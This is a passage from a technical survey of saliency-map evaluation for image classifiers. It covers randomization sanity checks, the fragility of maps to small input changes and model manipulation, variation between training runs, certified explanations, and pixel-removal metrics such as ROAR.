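So the regions that activate the lower layers most will usually also have the most effect on the randomized network's output, and a correct map should still highlight them.

ResNets show this even more clearly. Their skip connections add a layer's input to its output, so randomizing one layer changes only part of the sum. When Binder and colleagues randomized a late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores were still strongly correlated with the originals. The network had changed only a little, so a completely different map would have misrepresented it.

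These arguments show that a method with a lower similarity score is not necessarily better. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to establish whether randomization affects a map at all. They do not defend maps that stay the same when the class changes. Sixt and colleagues found such maps in fully trained networks, where neither noise in the comparison nor activations that survive randomization can explain the lack of change.

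### Two revised versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test. Their *Smooth MPRT* (for "model parameter randomisation test") reduces noise by averaging the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image, for both the trained and the randomized network, before comparing them. It also randomizes the layers from the bottom up. As Binder and colleagues' argument predicts, the gradient methods lost the most from these changes, while Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for a ResNet-18. However, averaging gradient maps over noisy copies turns them into SmoothGrad maps, so the test no longer examines the plain gradient that people use.

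*Efficient MPRT* does not compare the two maps directly. It randomizes the whole network at once and measures whether the map becomes more complex. To do this, it sorts the attributions into bins and computes the entropy $\xi$, which is low if most values fall into one bin and high if they are spread evenly:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

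Here $p_i$ is the share of values in bin $i$, $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ is the map of the random network. If 90% of the values fall into one bin and 10% into another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomization makes the split even, the entropy rises to 0.69 and the score is about 1.1. A map of pure noise is as complex before randomization as after, so it scores about 0 instead of ranking best.

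The new test changed the rankings considerably. Guided Backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original result. No method was best on all four combinations of network and dataset. On some combinations, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or a form of LRP scored slightly below random noise, which casts doubt on whether the score measures faithfulness. All ten methods changed to some degree under full randomization, so all of them passed when the test was treated as pass-or-fail.

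Hedström and colleagues also scored each version of the test from 0 to 1 on whether its results stayed stable after harmless changes to the image or network and changed after disruptive ones. Efficient MPRT beat the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, but often narrowly, and none of its scores was above 0.74. Entropy also does not depend on where the values are, so a map that moved from the dog to the sky without changing its mix of values would score 0 on Efficient MPRT.

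### What a pass is worth

A useless method can pass these tests. For example, a method could colour each pixel at random, using the network's weights to seed the random number generator. Any change to the weights would then produce a completely new map, giving the best possible similarity scores. Passing shows that a map depends on the weights in some way, but not that it depends on them correctly. Grad-CAM, for instance, passes but still highlights regions that a partly blind network cannot use.

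The same caution applies to changes designed to help methods pass the test. Gupta and Arora (2019) compute a map for every class and have the classes compete for each pixel, which helps existing methods pass. This may well correct a real fault, but other evidence is needed to show whether the remaining pixels are the ones the network relies on.

A failure is more informative than a pass, provided the analyst tests the same network and task they want to explain. If a hospital randomizes the last layer of its own classifier and the predictions change but the map of an X-ray does not, the map can't help anyone find an error in that layer. This check takes minutes and, unlike the label test, needs no retraining.

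Even so, the weight test compares a working network with one whose weights are random, which nobody would use. The hospital has the harder problem of distinguishing a classifier that examines the lung from one that reads the mark in the corner of the film. Both have trained weights, and they may be equally accurate on the hospital's own X-rays.

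## Maps that change when the prediction does not

In the randomization tests, a map fails if it stays the same when it should change, but the opposite failure is also possible. Suppose a hospital saves an X-ray twice with slightly different compression. The classifier gives both copies the same diagnosis with the same confidence, but the heat map highlights the lung in one and the shoulder in the other, so a radiologist would not know which map to believe.

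### Shifting every pixel value

A program can store the same MNIST digit with black as 0 and white as 1, or with black as −1 and white as 0. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) compared two networks that differ only in this convention. They trained the first, which had three layers of 1,024 ReLUs, on pixels between 0 and 1, and it reached 98.3% accuracy. They made the second by changing only the biases in the first layer.

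A unit in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b_1$ before its ReLU. If every image $x$ becomes $x + m$, the unit needs a new bias $b_2$ that cancels the shift:

$$w \cdot (x + m) + b_2 = w \cdot x + b_1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m$$

Here $m$ is −1 for every pixel, so the new bias is the old one plus the sum of the unit's weights. The later layers then receive the same numbers as before, so the two networks make identical predictions.

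The plain gradients are also identical, because a bias has no effect on the slopes as long as the same ReLUs are active. Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps too. Gradient times input did not, because it multiplies the same slopes by different pixel values:

| Pixel | Slope | Value, first network | Product | Value, second network | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
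| Stroke | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The first map highlights the stroke and the second highlights the background.

Integrated gradients also gave different maps when the baseline was zero, which is a black image for the first network and a white one for the second. The maps were the same when both networks used a black baseline, because shifting the baseline along with the image leaves the difference $x - \bar{x}$ unchanged. The criticism is therefore weaker than it first appears, since the maps that differed were comparing the input with different images. The risk is that an analyst leaves the baseline at zero without knowing what image that represents. Gradient times input doesn't let the analyst choose a baseline.

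Kindermans and colleagues then used a shift that varied across the image, based on a hand-drawn cat. They limited it to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible, and again adjusted the biases to cancel it. Gradient times input, integrated gradients with either baseline, and a form of LRP now showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from correlations in the data, was unaffected. The cat is easy to notice, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar distortion in an audio or language model could be hard to spot.

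SmoothGrad behaved like whatever method it averaged. Averaged plain gradients were the same for both networks, while averaged gradient-times-input maps differed.

### Nearly identical images

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and changed the image. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network, SqueezeNet, classified correctly, and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. They made maps with plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, and compared the maps from before and after the change by their rank correlation and by how many of their 1,000 most highlighted pixels they shared.

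Random noise was enough to disturb the maps. After randomly raising or lowering each pixel value by 8, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels remained there for all three methods. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image would share about 2%. But the overall shape of the maps hardly changed, so the noise mostly reshuffled pixels within the same regions. This would mislead someone who reads the map pixel by pixel more than someone who only wants to know which object it highlights.

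Changes designed to disturb the map lowered both measures much further, while the predicted class stayed the same and the network's confidence changed little. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the highlights moved to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

Influence functions, which estimate which training examples mattered most for a prediction, are not heat maps but had the same weakness. For a classifier of roses and sunflowers, an imperceptible change to the test image pushed an average of three of the five most influential training images out of the top five.

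Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can even choose the new map. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its map closely resembled that of a cat photograph, and another photograph so that its map spelled a sentence saying it was manipulated. They tested six methods on VGG-16, including integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and LRP, with 100 images each. The predicted class stayed the same in every case, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

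### Curvature and smoothing

A function with two inputs is enough to show how this can happen:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

The output is 1.00 at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. The highlight moves from one feature to the other because the points lie on opposite sides of the boundary where the ReLU switches on.

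Smooth networks can have the same problem if their slopes change quickly. For a small change $\delta$ in the input,

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. In a linear model $H$ is zero and the map never changes. Ghorbani and colleagues also considered the simplest curved model, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, where every slope changes by the same proportion:

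$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

Suppose each of $d$ inputs moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. Then $w \cdot \delta$ is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the weights all have the same absolute value and their squares add up to 1, that sum is $\sqrt{d}$. The sum is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 inputs and about 388 for a standard ImageNet picture with 150,528, so the same change per pixel has seven times the effect on the larger image. In line with this, the CIFAR-10 maps were less fragile than the ImageNet ones.

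In this simple model, the change that alters the slopes most also alters the output. Deeper networks have other directions in which the slopes change a lot but the output barely changes. Ghorbani and colleagues show this analytically for a two-layer network.

Dombrowski and colleagues turned the argument into a limit on how far a map can move. Consider all the images that get exactly the same class score. They form a surface, and the gradient at any point is at right angles to it, so the gradient turns quickly where the surface bends sharply. Let $n$ be the gradient scaled to length 1. For two images $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface,

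$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}| \; d(p, p_0)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby and $d$ is the distance along the surface. At a ReLU's crease the curvature is infinite, so the limit offers no protection.

Their remedy is to compute the map on a copy of the network that replaces each ReLU with a rounded version called softplus:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

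A large $\beta$ gives almost exactly a ReLU, while a small one rounds off the corner and tightens the limit on the curvature. With $\beta = 1$, the two-input example becomes stable:

| Network | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) |

On real photographs, softplus smoothing recovered the original maps from manipulated images. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were also much less successful. SmoothGrad gave similar protection, and Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent in a one-layer network if SmoothGrad's noise has a particular, nearly normal distribution. Softplus smoothing needs only one backward pass, compared with 10 to 50 for SmoothGrad.

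As with SmoothGrad, the drawback is that the map explains a smoothed version of the network. At (1.00, 0.99), the softplus function returns 1.69, while the original function returns 1.00.

### Networks altered to change their maps

A developer who wants to hide what a model uses can change the model instead of the image. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned trained networks to produce both correct answers and misleading maps. In one example, the LRP map for an income classifier initially gave high importance to race and sex. After fine-tuning, it no longer did, although the classifier was essentially as accurate as before.

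They did the same with three ImageNet networks. In one version, they aimed to make the map highlight the frame of the picture, whatever the picture showed. The table gives their results for Grad-CAM. They measured success on 10,000 photographs, using a threshold they chose themselves.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Photographs with a successfully altered map |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
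| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |

Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points across all the versions tested. The altered maps also appeared on photographs outside the training data, so the attacker did not need the images an auditor would use. Networks altered to mislead LRP often gave misleading Grad-CAM maps as well, though the reverse was less common.

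In a more ambitious version, the goal was to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in composite pictures of both. With Grad-CAM, the swap worked for 76% of the elephant maps and 87.5% of the fire-truck maps in ResNet-50, but almost never in DenseNet-121.

Heo and colleagues tested whether the extra training had changed which regions a network uses, which could make the new maps correct. They used a DenseNet that they had trained to hide the regions its Grad-CAM maps originally highlighted. They altered regions of each image in order of importance and measured how far the network's prediction fell. The original network's map still identified the regions that affected the altered network's prediction, while the altered network's own map did worse than a random order. This is good evidence that the new map was wrong, although the test covered only one network and one kind of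 manipulation.

Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong pixels even in a network that ends in global average pooling. Each cell in the feature map also responds to pixels outside its own square, so the network could pass evidence about an elephant in the middle of the picture to cells near the edge. The map would then correctly show which cells contributed to the prediction, but it would highlight the edge of the picture instead of the elephant.

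The slopes can change because training only constrains a model where there are data. If $x_1 = x_2$ in every row of a dataset, the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $100x_1 - 99x_2$ make the same prediction for every row, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (100, −99). *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) builds on a general theorem that if the data lie on a surface within the space of possible inputs, a function can keep its values on the surface and have any slopes at right angles to it.

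Tools that only query the model can also be fooled, because many of their queries are unlike the real data. An insurer can use this weakness to flatten a partial dependence plot (PDP). *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) exploits it against the two most popular model-agnostic attribution tools. As Sarpong and Commey summarise the result, a model can discriminate on real data while LIME and Kernel SHAP give explanations that look innocent.

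SmoothGrad maps were harder to manipulate, because shifting the slopes throughout a neighbourhood is harder than shifting them at a single point. To alter the maps convincingly, Heo and colleagues had to accept a drop of about 10 percentage points in VGG-19's top-five accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes). Adversarial training, however, did not prevent the manipulation of Grad-CAM.

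### Equally accurate networks

Maps can differ even without an attacker, because each training run uses different random starting weights and a different order of images. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), small ResNets trained repeatedly on CIFAR-10 had an average accuracy of 86.7% with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one run over another. The *Rashomon effect* is the existence of many different models that perform about equally well. According to *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), the statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term in 2001 and noticed then that such models give features different importance.

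Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much this affects heat maps. They trained 30 copies of each network on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The ResNet-18 copies reached between 87.4% and 89.1% accuracy. For each test image, they computed the average map $\mu$ over the 30 networks and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, and divided the overall size of one by that of the other:

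$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

An SNR (signal-to-noise ratio) below 1 means that the maps vary more from network to network than the size of what they share.

| Method | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| Gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
| SmoothGrad, applied to integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
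| Integrated gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Grad-CAM, earlier layer | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

Given the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the typical cosine similarity between the maps of two networks is roughly $\text{SNR}^2 / (1 + \text{SNR}^2)$. For ResNet-18, this is about 0.26 for plain gradients and 0.85 for Grad-CAM at the last layer.

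Part of Grad-CAM's lead may come from using SNR as the measure. Standard Grad-CAM maps have no negative values, so nothing cancels out when they are averaged. Maps filled with independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would have an SNR of 1.73 despite having nothing in common, which is higher than the 0.816 Grad-CAM scored for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. Woerl and colleagues found a similar ranking with SSIM, but only on four images.

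Further experiments tested what causes the variation. Starting every ResNet-18 from the same weights raised the ratio for gradients from 0.69 to 0.83, so the initial weights explain some of the variation and the random order of training some of the rest. Gradients were noisier in deeper networks and cleaner in wider ones. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling, which make a network nonlinear, caused the largest drop.

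The proposed remedy is to train many networks and average their maps, which reduces the noise by a factor equal to the square root of the number of networks. Thirty networks reduce it by a factor of 5.5, enough to raise the ratio for plain gradients from 0.59 to about 3.2. Averaging suits Woerl and colleagues' aim of using a classifier to learn about the world, for example what in a tissue sample predicts how a tumour will develop. It is much less suitable for a hospital that wants to check its one existing classifier, because an average over 30 networks can hide a fault that only that classifier has.

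Heat maps can vary more between network designs than between random starts. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, asked whether heat maps could reveal what makes an AI-generated picture look real to people. They used 1,367 pictures, each rated by 25 people, and six pretrained image networks. They kept each network's convolutional layers fixed and trained only a small add-on to predict the ratings, repeating the training ten times per network. The predictions had correlations of 0.50 to 0.63 with the ratings, out of a possible maximum of about 0.82 given the inconsistency in the ratings.

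Grad-CAM maps from different runs of the same network design agreed well, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. This is less reassuring than it seems because the feature maps were the same in every run. Between designs, Grad-CAM maps agreed only weakly to moderately, and LIME maps agreed even less. Maps from a method that masks small squares of the picture had an average correlation close to zero between designs, except for the two closely related VGG networks, where it was 0.35.

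Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between the networks. People's ratings of how real a picture looked were strongly correlated with their ratings of its technical quality. After Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part that quality could explain, the VGG predictions were almost unrelated to the authenticity ratings, while the other four networks' predictions kept a small relation to them. Averaging all 60 predictors also gave a higher correlation with the ratings (0.73) than any single network did, which suggests that the networks pick up different cues. Each map could therefore be a fair description of its own network, but none is good evidence of what people look at, even if the network's predictions correlate highly with people's ratings.

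### Whether the map or the network is unstable

Ghorbani and colleagues defend the methods they attacked. On their view, a gradient map correctly measures how sensitive the network is at one particular image, both before and after the change, so the map shows that the network is fragile. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) agrees that a faithful explanation of a model that behaves abruptly will also be abrupt. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves a version of this claim, showing that if tiny changes in the input can make the output jump, any explanation that tracks the model's local behaviour must jump too.

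In the experiments with altered images, the slopes jumped but the outputs did not. In the two-input example, the gradient at (1.00, 0.99) is (1, 0), which correctly implies that a very small increase in $x_2$ has no effect, but raising $x_2$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.09. The gradient is accurate for increases of up to 0.01 and misleading for larger ones, and people who want to know which features matter are usually asking about larger changes. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) makes the general point that if an explanation changes much more than the model does around some input, it must predict the effect of changes badly somewhere in that neighbourhood.

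The defence is therefore strongest for retrained networks, which may use different evidence. It fails for the shifted pixels, because both networks respond identically to the digit and there is no instability to report. It is doubtful for the manipulated networks, because the old map predicted the altered DenseNet's behaviour better than the new map did.

Stability alone is also easy to achieve. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that the least sensitive explanation is one that never changes. Fokkema and colleagues proved that, for some models, stable advice cannot always be useful. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues more hopefully that findings shared by several robust explanations should bring us closer to how the model works. This is plausible, but the shared findings could also come from a weakness common to the explanation methods.

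### Recent work on stable maps

Some researchers now try to guarantee that a map will not change. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) do this for individual pixels. They make 100 noisy copies of an image, draw a map for each, and mark the highest-scoring pixels, such as the top 30%. They certify a pixel as marked or unmarked if statistical bounds show that it would have that status in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies. The certificate holds, with 99.9% confidence, for every altered image within a certain distance of the original.

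They applied this certification to 12 methods and five networks. On ResNet-18, when the maps were drawn over the input pixels, almost no pixels were certified for plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation. LRP did much better, and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the results, did best. All methods were more stable at the network's last spatial layer. But at that layer, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation produced nearly constant grid patterns, which had many certified pixels but located the right object no better than chance.

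The guarantee also covers only very small changes. The standard setting allows a total distance of 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, spreading that change evenly over a standard photograph shifts each value by less than a tenth of one brightness level. Ghorbani and colleagues moved every value by 8 levels, a total distance about 120 times as large. A certificate applies to the combined result of the noisy copies, not to the original map. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) calls certified explanations an emerging field.

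Another approach is to train networks whose slopes change more slowly. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combined adversarial training with blurring the feature maps of an early layer. Adversarial training alone concentrated the saliency maps on fewer pixels and made them more stable under random noise. Adding the blur preserved most of that concentration and made the maps even more stable. The 65 participants in a study found the resulting maps more trustworthy, which is evidence that the maps are plausible.

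Accuracy fell from 90.9% with ordinary training to 80.8% with both changes on CIFAR-10, and from 96.3% to 66.6% on Imagenette. Bhusal and colleagues also measured how much the maps change relative to the change in the class scores, which is closer to the problem of maps that change when the prediction does not. Adversarial training worsened this measure, and blurring the feature maps recovered part of the loss. Ordinary networks still scored best on all three datasets, for both plain gradients and integrated gradients.

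## Tests that remove pixels or plant a known answer

Researchers do not know the correct map for an ordinary trained network. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that if they knew which pixels mattered to the network, they would not need to estimate each pixel's importance. Randomization tests avoid this problem by checking only whether a map changes, so they cannot confirm that a map centred on the lung is right. To score accuracy, researchers remove the highlighted pixels and measure the effect, compare the map with the outline of the object, or build artificial tasks where they know the answer.

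### Deletion and insertion curves

If a map is right, removing its top-ranked pixels should lower the predicted class's probability more than removing other pixels. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) turned this idea into two scores in *RISE*. For the *deletion* score, a program blanks out the highest-ranked pixels a few at a time and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The score is the area under this probability curve, and a smaller area is better. For the *insertion* score, the program starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

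Suppose a picture of a dog has four equal regions and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. Two maps rank the regions differently:

| Order of removal | Nothing removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A: face, body, grass, sky | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Map B: sky, grass, face, body | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.54 |

The area for map A is

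$$0.25 \times \left(\tfrac{0.9}{2} + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + \tfrac{0.0}{2}\right) \approx 0.24$$

Map A wins because the probability collapses as soon as the face disappears.

The result depends on what replaces the pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided a plain background for insertion because the classifier can classify an oval patch on an empty canvas as a balloon. They avoided blurring for deletion because a good classifier can infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

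They used these scores to compare their own method, RISE, with three others on ImageNet. For ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.123 and an insertion score of 0.677. RISE did better on both, with 0.108 and 0.727, but it needed 8,000 runs of the network per image. LIME came second and Grad-CAM third, ahead of a sliding grey square. RISE has an advantage here because it finds important pixels by hiding parts of the image, as the test does.

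According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the deletion score favours maps that concentrate on a few important regions, while the insertion score favours maps that are more spread out. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) found that the two scores ranked methods differently on 100 ImageNet pictures. RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50 compared with 0.28 for DeepLIFT, but DeepLIFT had the better deletion score, 0.014 compared with 0.044 for RISE.

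A more basic objection, which also applies to occlusion, is that the probability may fall only because a half-erased photograph is unlike the network's training images. To measure this effect, Hooker and colleagues blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, which cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%. Most of the information was therefore still in the damaged photographs, but the original network had not been trained to use it.

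### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed *ROAR* (remove and retrain), which works as follows:

1. Train a network and draw a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour of the dataset.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

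The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the map. The experiment tested removing 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, with five networks trained at each level. For comparison, it also tested removing pixels at random and removing those marked by an edge detector. Neither ranking uses the network, so any useful saliency method should beat both.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first checked its procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label. Features were removed in the order of the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

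The table shows the new networks' accuracy after removal of 90% of the pixels, for photographs of food (Food-101) and of birds (Birdsnap).

| Ranking of pixels | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 75.7% | 59.8% |
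| SmoothGrad | 83.1% | 65.0% |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 15.7% | 9.2% |

Removing the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest barely reduced accuracy. SmoothGrad was the worst method in the table, but squaring the gradients before averaging them made it one of the best. On ImageNet, removing the pixels ranked highest by this variant, SmoothGrad-squared, reduced accuracy to 11.1%, compared with 63.5% for random removal.

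Part of the difference arises because ROAR ranked pixels for the plain methods by signed value, so a pixel with a strongly negative slope counted as one of the least important. The usual heat maps show absolute values, which rank pixels in the same order as squares do. When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation maps without averaging, all three did slightly better than random. The worse-than-random finding therefore applies to the signed rankings, not to the maps people usually look at. But slightly better than random is still poor, and squaring alone does not explain the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-squared.

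Hooker and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM, but two later papers did, using CIFAR-10, where retraining takes less compute. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM was among the methods that clearly outperformed the rest, while integrated gradients did poorly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that removing the pixels chosen by integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation did not lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM scored slightly better than the paper's own method. The difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed their own method's maps, which suggests that Grad-CAM had benefited from its smoothness.

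### Objections to retraining

The maps explain the original network, but the test measures the accuracy of a new one. Suppose the original network recognises dogs by their faces, and a correct map marks the face. After the face is removed, the new network can learn to use the tail instead, so accuracy stays high and the correct map scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features cause this problem. They measured accuracy at several levels of removal because it should drop sharply once all these features are gone.

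*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if a map marks a bird exactly, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and its outline may be enough to identify the species. A very precise map could then score worse than a rough one.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that a map with no information about the network can get a better score than a correct map. In a simplified version of the paper's example, each input has two features that are randomly 0 or 1, and the label equals the first. A well-trained network uses the first feature, while a faulty one uses the second. A correct map of the faulty network marks the second feature. Removing that feature leaves the first one intact, so a new network reaches 100% accuracy and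 the correct map gets the worst possible score. A fixed map that always marks the first feature lowers accuracy to 50% for both networks, which is the best possible score. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label the marked pixels contain. This matches what the network uses only if the network has learned the task well, which a hospital can't assume if it suspects a fault in its classifier.

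The shape of the removed area matters too. Song and colleagues removed 90% of each photograph in a bird dataset, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle, without using the network to choose what to remove. New networks reached 62% accuracy with scattered pixels missing but only 5% with the rectangle missing. Removing scattered pixels does little damage because their neighbours show roughly what was there.

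If compact shapes score better, blurring a map should improve its score. Blurring can't add information about the network, because it uses only the map. Song and colleagues blurred maps from several methods on three datasets, and accuracy after retraining fell in 76 of 81 comparisons. They got nearly the same result, 78 of 81, with *ROAD* (remove and debias), a variant designed to reduce the information that leaks through the shape of the holes. Across the unblurred methods, the smoothness of the removed areas accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy. Blurring had no consistent effect on Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse.

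This makes the success of SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. The network may have relied on whole objects, but removing them would also do more damage for the same reason the rectangle did. Song and colleagues do not want researchers to abandon ROAR, but they recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the scores.

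### How far the scores agree

Scores that measure the same property should rank saliency methods in roughly the same order. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, one network with 86% accuracy, four saliency methods and an edge detector. They did not include ROAR, which scores a method as a whole and cannot score individual maps.

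One score was the average fall in the network's confidence as up to 100 pixels were removed, starting with the most important. A second score used the opposite order, so a good map should cause only a small fall. The two scores gave opposite rankings. Gradient times input and SHAP did best on the first. On the second, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) did best, and gradient times input came last.

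Tomsett and colleagues offer explanations for this reversal. An edge detector ranks large areas of even colour lowest, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that the network needs. Gradient times input and SHAP give some pixels negative values, so the lowest-ranked pixels are those that supposedly count against the class. Removing them first did more harm than removing pixels at random, except on images where the network was less confident.

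The replacement colour also changed the rankings. Gradient times input came first when the removed pixels were replaced with the dataset's average colour, and SHAP came first when they were replaced with random colours. For each saliency method, the correlation between image scores under the two replacements was between 0.57 and 0.77, even though the same pixels were removed. A third score changes one pixel at a time and compares the effect with the pixel's attribution. It was close to zero on average for every method, and its correlation with the first score was 0.34 for gradient maps and 0.00 for SHAP.

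They also checked whether a score ranks the methods in the same order on every image, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank. So the method with the best average score may not give the best map for a particular X-ray.

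They tested only one network on small images, and say their results show that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are. Later work has not settled on one score. Song and colleagues call the choice still contentious, and Binder and colleagues' removal test favoured Guided Backpropagation, which had done badly when researchers randomized the weights.

### Overlap with the object

Another common test checks whether the map covers the object the network predicted. This is easy to score because many datasets include hand-drawn boxes or outlines. But a correct map can fall outside the object, as Draelos and Carin argued. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a car partly by the road.

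A saliency map can show the evidence for a label correctly and still fail to outline the object. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a duck classifier. Suppose the probability that a picture is labelled "duck" is 0.8 given a patch with a duck's head, 0.7 given its body, 0.4 given water and 0.3 given its feet. Ducks in photographs usually sit on water, so their feet are seldom visible. A map with these values is correct, but no brightness threshold can separate the duck from its background, because any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water.

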